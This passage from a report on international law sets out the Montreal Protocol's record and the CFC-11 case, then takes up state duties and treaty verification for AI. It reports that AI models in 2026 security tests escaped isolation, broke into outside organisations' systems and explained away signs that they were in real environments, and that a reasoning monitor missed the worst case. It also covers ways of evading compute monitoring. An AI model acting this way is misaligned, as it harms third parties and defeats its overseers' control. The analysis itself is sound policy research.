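Members may not trade the controlled gases with non-members or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Later agreements extended the ban. In 1997, for example, governments prohibited trade in the pesticide methyl bromide with states that had not accepted the controls on it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

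Developing countries could increase their use of CFCs at first and had until 2010 to stop producing them for nearly all purposes. Rich countries had to stop by 1996.

Since 1990 a fund has paid the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying with the treaty. If a factory line costs $3 million with a substitute and would have cost $2 million with CFCs, the fund pays the $1 million difference. Governments refill it every three years. In 2023 they agreed on nearly $1 billion. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The work now includes replacing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later generation of refrigerants that do not harm ozone but warm the climate.

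A member that breaks the rules goes before an Implementation Committee, which usually recommends a plan with deadlines for returning to compliance, and sometimes financial help. The members can also issue a caution or suspend a state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade. Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports, foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. Recent cases are milder. In 2025 Libya came back into compliance with its limits on HCFCs, an earlier substitute for CFCs. That year the members also found four states, including Iceland, in breach for reporting their 2024 data late.

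The Protocol's most unusual feature is that each member agrees in advance to let the others tighten its obligations. To bring forward a deadline for a gas already on the list, governments adopt an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new ratification. If they cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice they have always agreed unanimously. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By November 2025, 169 of the 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. A state can also leave the Protocol after giving notice, so it does not give up its sovereignty by joining.

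### The state of the ozone layer

The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. Every four years, scientists assess the ozone layer for the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In the 2022 assessment, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

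The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to compliance. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. Emissions can't explain such a large change within a year, and the Ozone Secretariat attributes it mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds. The level of ozone-depleting gases changes far more steadily. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

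### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 was used mainly in insulating foam, which releases it slowly. Foams and old equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so scientists expected emissions to shrink as this stock ran down, and the concentration in the air to fall faster each year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that CFC-11 emissions had risen. The gas's atmospheric concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year in 2015–2017.

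A rough calculation shows how a slower fall in CFC-11 reveals new emissions. The gas lasts about 57.5 years on average, so air at 247 parts per trillion, about the 2007 level, loses 4.3 parts a year. If the concentration falls by only 2.1, emissions must have replaced the other 2.2. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so emissions were about 53,000 tonnes a year. At the later level of 230 parts, the yearly loss is 4.0 and the observed fall 1.0, so emissions were about 72,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model and estimated emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

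The fall could also have slowed because less of the gas was being destroyed in the stratosphere or because air was moving differently between layers. In simulations, such changes accounted for at most half of the apparent rise. They also could not explain why the gap between the Northern Hemisphere, where most emissions occur, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50%.

Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. The observatory receives air from that region in autumn. Every autumn since 2009, levels of two industrial gases that the region emits in large quantities had risen and fallen together at the observatory. After 2012, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them.

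Montzka and colleagues also considered sources that would not breach the treaty. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but an increase from demolition should have appeared first in rich countries, and American emissions were falling. If the production reports were accurate, existing stocks of CFC-11 would have had to leak twice as fast as they had fifteen years earlier. Unreported new production was more likely. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who was not involved in the study, called it "rogue production" to the Associated Press (2018). As of May 2018, nobody had publicly shown which country was responsible.

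Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in several Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies and said it had found illegal use at only a few.

A year after the first paper, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sample the air often enough to catch individual plumes of pollution. The spikes of CFC-11 there had grown since 2012. The team used weather models to trace the plumes mainly to Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces, as its members recount in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs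 back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China in 2014–2017 were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2008–2012. That increase was 40% to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

The source of the rest is unknown. Rigby's team found no significant increase in any other region with long-term, frequent measurements, but much of the world has no such measurements. Scientists had put most of the older stations in remote places so that local pollution would not distort the global average. These stations can detect that someone is breaking the agreement, but usually not where.

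By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level. Global emissions dropped by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, which was roughly their level before the rise. Scientists published both results in early 2021.

The timing suggests that exposure helped. The Conversation (2019) reported that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. In 2020, a court in Zhejiang province convicted a foam manufacturer of using CFC-11. But air samples cannot distinguish the effect of these measures from a change in the price of substitutes. They also give only a rough idea of how much CFC-11 the factories had made, since most of it was still in the foam. Estimates of the addition to the world's stock range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

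The Protocol's members asked for more information but never formally found China in breach. The Implementation Committee works mainly from the figures that governments report, and China had reported no such production. Its government may not have known about the factories, or may have chosen not to look for them. People outside China took about five years to notice the production.

### Other unexplained gases

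A larger discrepancy, in emissions of HFC-23, remains unexplained. This gas is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. It does not harm ozone, but it is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases, and the Kigali Amendment requires members to destroy it as far as practicable. In 2025 the treaty's scientific and technical panels told governments that 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes more HFC-23 was entering the air each year than known sources could account for. This excess has roughly the same warming effect as 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

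The discrepancy widened from 2015, when a UN carbon market stopped paying factories to destroy the gas. The technical panel noted the coincidence but called any link speculative. One delegation wanted the panels to look at eastern China, where the reported and measured figures had diverged. Others objected to naming a region, and the final text left it out, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In 2026 governments asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily.

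Some emissions may be legal. The Protocol exempts chemicals that manufacturers use up as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. Governments allowed this on the assumption that only 0.5% of production would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption no longer holds. Together with debris from spacecraft, feedstock emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At the 2025 meeting, governments could not agree even to request voluntary information about one such use, the production of a halon for making a pesticide. Air samples cannot show whether a leak broke the rules, because leaks from exempt and illegal processes look alike.

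More stations would help locate the sources. Advisers to the treaties have identified ten places for new ones, and in 2025 governments set aside $100,000 to continue planning. In 2026 they discussed who would run the stations, pay for them, share the data and bear any liability, but reached no decision. The existing network is shrinking, and the WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery is disappearing (Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026)).

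A government that hosts a monitoring station near its own factories may be collecting evidence against itself, which could explain some of the reluctance to host one. The CFC-11 case suggests a partial solution, since the stations that traced emissions to eastern China were in South Korea and Japan. Downwind neighbours can monitor a polluter without its consent, but only if they can afford the stations and the wind carries the emissions to them.

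### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

The fall in CFCs is beyond doubt. The reasons for it are harder to establish, because several favourable conditions were present at once.

One was that the United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the long-run effects on the country of the original Protocol's cuts, in billions of 1985 dollars:

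| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All members cut | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit came from skin cancer deaths avoided over many decades, so the totals depend heavily on how the agency valued a life and on its forecasts. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits fifty times over, they would still have exceeded the cost of acting alone. The Protocol was hardly a sacrifice for a country in this position. Self-interest is enough to explain why the United States complied, without any legal duty to its neighbours, but American self-interest does not explain why India or China joined.

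The industry was also easy to regulate. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. This concentration can be compared with that of advanced AI chip production. The large CFC producers were also best placed to sell substitutes. Once they expected controls at home, they had reason to want the same controls on their foreign competitors.

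Many substitutes for CFCs were not yet on the market when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although cheap substitutes are probably the most popular explanation for its success. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. The Protocol guaranteed that anyone who developed a replacement would have customers, so the low cost of complying was partly a result of the treaty.

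Methyl bromide came under the same treaty as CFCs, with the same fund and the same procedure for breaches, but its replacements were slow to arrive. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except for a few purposes such as quarantine. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate alternative, and the treaty's members let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005. The exemptions shrank gradually and lasted until 2016. The treaty still worked, but the phase-out took over a decade longer than planned in the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs. This is good evidence that the cost of substitutes mattered a great deal.

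Trade restrictions and money better explain why developing countries joined. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production before it joined in 1992, and observers commonly credit the threat to its car and electronics exports. China and India held out for financial help and joined in 1991 and 1992, after governments had agreed to create the fund. The trade ban was coming into force in the same years, so it is hard to tell whether the ban or the money mattered more. They may have worked only in combination, as Barrett's analysis of penalties and payments would suggest.

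These explanations are all about what governments wanted, so they don't fully explain the CFC-11 case. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China stood to lose trade and future payments if it broke the rules. But foam manufacturers saved money by using the banned gas, and inspectors seldom came.

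## Legal arguments that states must prevent harm from AI on their territory

The foam manufacturers that used CFC-11 were private companies, but China had joined the Montreal Protocol, which obliged it to stop them. AI has no comparable treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Lawyers who think states must stop their AI companies from harming people abroad have therefore had to derive that duty from older, more general rules.

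### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Researchers disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, and Druzin and colleagues think the principle should apply to this kind of disagreement.

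Druzin and colleagues then connect precaution to the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. In a 2022 case against Australia, it considered dangers that rising seas could pose ten to fifteen years later. By the same reasoning, a state would have to assess the danger from AI and set up a system to license and supervise the work, whether a ministry or a private company does it. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, and not only to threats from people, so Druzin and colleagues think it would also cover an AI system that had escaped human control.

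The precautionary principle's uncertain legal standing is a weak point in the argument, and its proponents' own footnotes cite much of the authority against them. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thought in 2007 that it covered only the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in discussing climate change and environmental damage, so applying that endorsement to AI is an inference. On a weaker reading, the principle permits governments to regulate an uncertain risk but doesn't require them to. That would help a government defend its AI rules against a trade complaint, but it wouldn't oblige an unwilling government to adopt any.

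The unsettled status of the precautionary principle may matter less than it seems, because the duty to prevent transboundary harm already covers plausible but unproven risks. A lawyer could argue from that duty instead.

The lawyer would still need to show that the risk is plausible. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A court might accept the survey as an indication of risk, but it records opinions, whereas the judges who ruled on climate change had decades of measurements. Better evidence may come from a new UN scientific panel on AI. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* describes it as an independent body of forty experts who will assess existing research on the technology's risks and opportunities. If governments come to trust the panel, judges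 could use its reports much as they used those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Some critics accept that the risk is possible but still oppose regulation. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reduce a risk, not requiring a rule's expected benefits to exceed its costs. They add that Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of precaution, accepts it for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that states may do nothing, but it doesn't establish how much a government should do. Druzin and colleagues also leave the form of regulation to others, so a state could pass a fairly weak licensing law and say that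 it had complied.

The argument is least developed for victims abroad. It covers them in a single paragraph, which relies mainly on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage that activities on their territory cause to people outside it. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024. Six young Portuguese people had complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other states, and the Court held that they were not within the jurisdiction of the other 32.

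Druzin and colleagues also favour human rights law because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints under it. But the United States has ratified the civil rights treaty and never accepted the Committee's power to hear individual complaints, while China has signed the treaty without ratifying it. A foreign victim of an American or Chinese company's AI therefore could not bring such a complaint against either country.

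### A patchwork of older duties

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, also consider less extreme harms. They think lawyers have confused matters by asking whether due diligence is a rule, a principle or something else. In their view, it is a standard of care that appears in many separate rules, which they call a patchwork, and a state must meet it in each.

They take two of these rules to apply to AI in general. The *Corfu Channel* rule forbids states from knowingly tolerating harmful acts on their territory. It applies however minor the harm, but only to acts that violate another state's rights, such as interference in an election. The no-harm principle requires significant harm, but it applies even if the activity is lawful. For example, if an AI company legally tests a robot near a border and the robot wrecks a substation on the other side, the damage would raise a question under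 the no-harm principle even though nobody meant to violate anyone's rights.

International law also includes some narrower rules. States must review new weapons for legality before they adopt them, which is one of the few international duties to examine a technology before using it. Under a telecommunications treaty, members are to prevent electrical apparatus from disrupting other members' telecommunication installations. Neither rule covers ordinary commercial AI systems very well, but both weaken the claim that international law doesn't address machines whose effects cross borders.

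When Coco and Dias wrote the chapter in July 2021, they thought that a state breached the no-harm principle only once harm had occurred and the state had failed to compensate the victim. Under the 2025 climate opinion, carelessness alone can now be a breach. If that also holds outside climate law, a government that lets companies run dangerous AI systems unsupervised could be in breach before any harm occurs.

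The technology has moved even further. They advise states to check that an AI system is predictable and explainable before using it, and otherwise to avoid machine learning and perhaps go back to older programs that follow explicit rules. Nobody can fully explain how today's leading models reach their answers, so this advice would rule out nearly all of them. Hardly any government would think it reasonable to give up the technology. The other proposals have aged better, especially assessments that continue throughout a system's life.

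Just Security's analysis, which grew out of work at the non-profit Partnership on AI, applies the same ideas to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. It is more cautious, saying that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow agents to be developed and used on their territory. The duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign states. But an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while agents are useful partly because nobody has to foresee each thing they do.

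### Governments that deny the rule

Governments have argued for more than a decade over the closely related question of whether a state must stop harmful computer activity that starts on its territory. Several have published their views.

Costa Rica holds that states have a general obligation to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, and that this applies to non-physical harm done through computer networks, such as disinformation campaigns that injure individuals. In 2022, criminals paralysed several Costa Rican ministries with ransomware. Coco and Dias list Finland, France and the Netherlands among the states that treat due diligence as an obligation. The African Union also treated it as an obligation in a 2024 common position.

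The United States disagrees. In a collection of national statements that the UN published in 2021, it wrote that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation under international law. This goes further than its objection to the climate opinion, which was about extending an accepted duty. In its own statement that year, the United Kingdom denied only that there is yet a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Israel's deputy attorney general reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 speech. New Zealand, which once took France to court over nuclear fallout, said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced such a rule exists.

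Talks at the UN have not settled the matter. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for wrongful acts by computer, but they put this in a list of voluntary norms. A working group open to all UN members ended in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent forum, leaving the disagreement for later talks there.

The two sides differ mainly over the burden of proof. The United States and Britain look for state practice and legal conviction specific to computer activity, or at least broad enough to include it, and find too little. Costa Rica, like Coco and Dias, assumes that a general rule covers a new technology unless states have made an exception. Courts have mostly reasoned as Costa Rica does. The Trail tribunal had no earlier case on air pollution, and the judges in *Corfu Channel* did not ask whether states had a settled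 practice about mines in particular. But the 2015 norm is a problem for this view, because governments seldom adopt as voluntary a rule they believe already binds them. Costa Rica's supporters can answer that a UN report all states accepted in 2021 says the norms do not replace or alter binding obligations.

Self-interest probably explains some of the pattern. If a state breaches international law, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Accepting a duty to prevent harm would give other states more grounds for countermeasures against a country that hosts a large share of the world's servers and technology companies. The American denial of this duty is still important legal evidence, especially since many of the companies concerned are based in the United States.

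These statements are about computer activity in general, and not every AI harm fits that description. If an AI system in one country helped design a pathogen that spread to another, the dispute over cyberspace would have little bearing on the claim.

### Which state is responsible

Unlike a smelter, an AI system can be in several places at once. Suppose a company in country A trains a model, a data centre in country B runs it, and a customer in country C gives it a task. While carrying out the task, the model disables a hospital's computers in country D.

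| Country | What its government can control | What care might involve |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer's home | How the company trains, tests and releases the model | Safety tests, compulsory reports of incidents |
| B, where the servers are | The machines and who rents them | Checks on customers, records, power to cut off access |
| C, the customer's home | The person who gives the instructions | Investigation and prosecution |

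The duty to prevent harm isn't confined to one state, so D could complain to all three. Its territorial case is strongest against B, where the harmful activity physically ran. But B may have known the least, because a data centre rents out computing power to thousands of customers and doesn't normally look at what they do with it. A knows the most about the model but may have no power over servers abroad. It can regulate its own company's conduct overseas, though lawyers disagree about how far it must do so.

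*From Compute to Coercion* proposes addressing B's problem through the companies that provide computing power. These companies can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and suspend access. Under the proposal, the duty in international law falls on the state, which meets it by regulating the companies, with stricter rules where the possible harm is worse or the provider has more control over the customer. This resembles licensing a smelter, and it gives D something specific to ask about.

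The proposal helps less when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the company's home state cannot recall it. That state could have been careless only in allowing the release, perhaps years before the damage and without knowing who would cause it.

### What a government ought to know

Coco and Dias argue that states already know enough about AI to be on notice. Researchers have shown many times that AI systems fail in situations they were not trained for. A state that lets its companies use facial recognition abroad on an ethnic group the software has not learned to recognise should know that the software will make mistakes. They conclude that a state cannot use AI's unpredictability as an excuse, because that unpredictability is well known.

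This argument works for the facial recognition example, where the kind of error and the likely victims are both clear, but it is too broad as a general rule. A government can know that factories sometimes leak without knowing that a particular factory is about to poison a river. If general awareness were enough, every state with an AI company would count as knowing of every accident, and the knowledge requirement would have no effect.

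Reports by AI companies provide more specific knowledge. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The assessment found that the models were reckless, meaning that they would take harmful actions to complete a task, and that they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports. When it recreated the conditions of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic doubts how well these simulations predict real-world behaviour.

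A government that reads this can no longer say such accidents are unforeseeable. It would have had a better excuse before 2026, because Anthropic says that even its own pre-release tests had not led it to expect a problem this severe.

When published reports are used as evidence of what a state knew, the state is presumed to know more the more openly its companies describe their failures, while a state whose companies publish nothing may appear unaware of the risks. The duty to seek out information about risks partly corrects for this. Governments can also require companies to report. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to notify it of critical safety incidents. What a Californian agency learns can count against the United States, because a federation is responsible under international law for its constituent states.

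### Harm that is not physical

The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to harm with physical consequences. Some harm caused by software would probably qualify. If an AI system shuts down a hospital's equipment and patients die, the deaths are physical harm, even though a signal crossed the border instead of smoke. Stolen data, a damaged database or a disinformation campaign are harder to fit within the articles.

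Coco and Dias think that the Commission adopted the limit only for practical reasons and that the underlying custom is wider. They point to cases and treaties in which states have taken account of lost revenue, the cost of relocating people and even anxiety about nuclear damage. They also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the Commission's early work on the subject and wrote in a 1983 report that he had never meant to restrict it to ecology. But in the same sentence he refers to "activities involving the physical uses of territory", so the quotation better supports a duty to prevent physical harm outside the environment than a duty to prevent non-physical harm. Costa Rica cites the report only for physical harm outside the environment. For non-physical harm it relies on a 1936 treaty about radio propaganda, which Coco and Dias also use, but this is rather little practice to support a modern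 rule about data.

Emissions from AI data centres avoid the difficulty and fit the old doctrine better than any other harm connected with AI. A data centre that burns gas for its electricity is a fixed plant with a chimney. If its exhaust drifts into the next country, a court could apply the law since Trail almost unchanged. The climate opinion covers its greenhouse gases. The same law applies whether the electricity runs an AI model or an aluminium works, so a ruling on such a plant would not cover what the models do.

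### A claim over the 2026 test incidents

Besides Anthropic's four incidents, similar ones at OpenAI, Meta and Google were made public in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its investigation after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, CNN reported a similar case at Meta. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that an outside firm ran the test and apparently set it up wrongly, and that Gemini reportedly took no information. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been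 one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed such an incident.

It is unclear whether any of the victims were abroad. Anthropic's July account does not name the three organisations it covers or their countries. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, which suggests that the Commission did not know. A claim by one state against another over these incidents is therefore hypothetical.

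In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, harmful software that the model had published ran on fifteen outside systems. Suppose one of them belonged to a Norwegian company that spent $300,000 on repairs, and the developer and test machines were in the United States. Norway could easily show that the harm crossed from American territory into its own, but a court might well find $300,000 too little to count as significant harm between two countries. Norway would have a stronger case if it complained about the risk, since the same carelessness could have let a model into the systems of a hospital or a power grid.

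Norway would next have to show what the United States should have done, and the companies' own explanations would help. Anthropic wrote that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In September it said that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. These are ordinary precautions, and a government could require them without holding back AI research much.

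The United States would answer that a reasonable government was not expected to regulate such tests in early 2026. This is a strong defence, because even the EU's AI Act, which is much more demanding than most countries' laws, exempts research. The defence is weaker after so many disclosures, so a similar accident in 2027 would give Norway a considerably better case.

Proving where the harm came from would depend almost entirely on the company. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its tests. That search missed the fourth, which came to light in August, and the company then scanned about 481 million records without finding others as serious. No foreign government could have run these searches. At Trail, by contrast, anyone downwind could see the smoke and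 measure it with an instrument.

Even a company's own monitoring can fail. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. To make the law work here, the most useful step for a host state may be to require companies to keep complete records and hand them over after an accident. Norway could also ask a court to accept circumstantial evidence, as the International Court of Justice did for Britain in *Corfu Channel*, but it would first need a court with jurisdiction over the United States.

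In another incident, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute is part of the British government, so its conduct counts as the United Kingdom's. If the model entered a system abroad, the legal question would be whether Britain itself had violated the other state's rights, rather than how closely it should supervise private companies. Britain's doubts about due diligence would therefore be no defence.

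### Regulating through the market

Bada's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive directly asked OpenAI, the company responsible, to publish complete records of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for the wider community. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reports that he argued for open AI models at the UN Security Council in September. He spoke there as the head of an injured company and wanted better access to defensive tools as a remedy.

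The European Commission is using its power over companies that sell in Europe. The AI Act requires developers who operate in the EU to be transparent and to reduce the risks from their models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate suspected breaches and fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. By early December it was still assessing their replies, and Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January.

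This route avoids most of the obstacles in Norway's hypothetical claim. The Commission does not need the United States to consent, or proof that Washington was careless. It can ask the company for the evidence directly. It may not need a European victim, because its authority comes from the company's presence in the European market. Ports have similar leverage over uninsured tankers.

The Commission still faces a legal problem because the models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by Stanciuc, thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the research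 exemption applies in full, the Act would not cover the stage at which companies run their newest models without the usual safeguards.

Market power also has limits that a duty between states does not. A developer that never sells in Europe can ignore the Commission, and fines go to the public budget rather than to the organisation whose systems the model entered. Few other governments could copy the method, because an AI company would probably change its testing to keep access to the European market but could leave Costa Rica's without much loss. A country that size could make few claims against the company's home state, and one of them would rest on the customary duty, which the United States denies exists.

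## Proposed AI agreements compared with the pollution treaties

A treaty on AI would bind the states that joined it, whether or not they accept a customary duty to prevent harm. Researchers and officials have drafted or outlined several such treaties, and most of the tools in them have counterparts in the agreements on ozone, acid rain or oil spills.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training), and it would approve and monitor runs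 between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models released by 2025 were already above the upper limit.

### Measuring what leaves no plume

The monitoring stations traced CFC-11 to eastern China without China's help because the gas blew across the sea to them. Training an AI model sends nothing recognisable across a border, so inspectors have to look for the chips and electricity it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible data centres of different sizes are, measuring size by the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

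| Size (H100s) | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape notice if its owner tried to hide it. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify the owners of most of the rest but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

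AI sites would also become harder to detect as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 in a year and 370 in three years, and the site would soon be too small for satellites to pick out. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. By contrast, a tonne of CFC-11 does much the same damage whenever someone releases it, and the ozone treaty never had to restrict chemistry research.

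Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. That is too much to hide in a home. A business with its own meter would also stand out, because most businesses use far less power at night and the chips run around the clock. The British Columbia power company BC Hydro compared readings along its lines to find cannabis growers stealing electricity at sites of about this size, and reduced the theft by over 80%.

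A developer could instead hide the chips at a larger business, behind its electricity meter, and finding them would then require on-site inspections. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP in two years takes about 20,000 H100s, and only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal that many in one place. Splitting the chips across smaller sites gives the developer far more places to hide them, but each site adds another chance of being caught. Inspecting a random 3% of the possible hosts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 hidden sites. Parshall estimates that many scenarios would require about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, roughly 30,000 a year.

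This might catch a company that was hiding from its own government, as the Chinese foam manufacturers may have been. It is much less useful against a government that cheats, which can control both the power companies and the inspectors. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

Inspectors need to know what the chips in a state's declared data centres are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can usually detect training hidden among work that runs finished models within a day. The best evasion method was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, and takes the US–Soviet nuclear treaty START as its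 model.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually be confident in the results, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. They also point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule reduces the danger. The Montreal Protocol converts tonnes of gas into lost ozone, but nobody can make a similar conversion from FLOP to harm.

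### Chips as trade leverage

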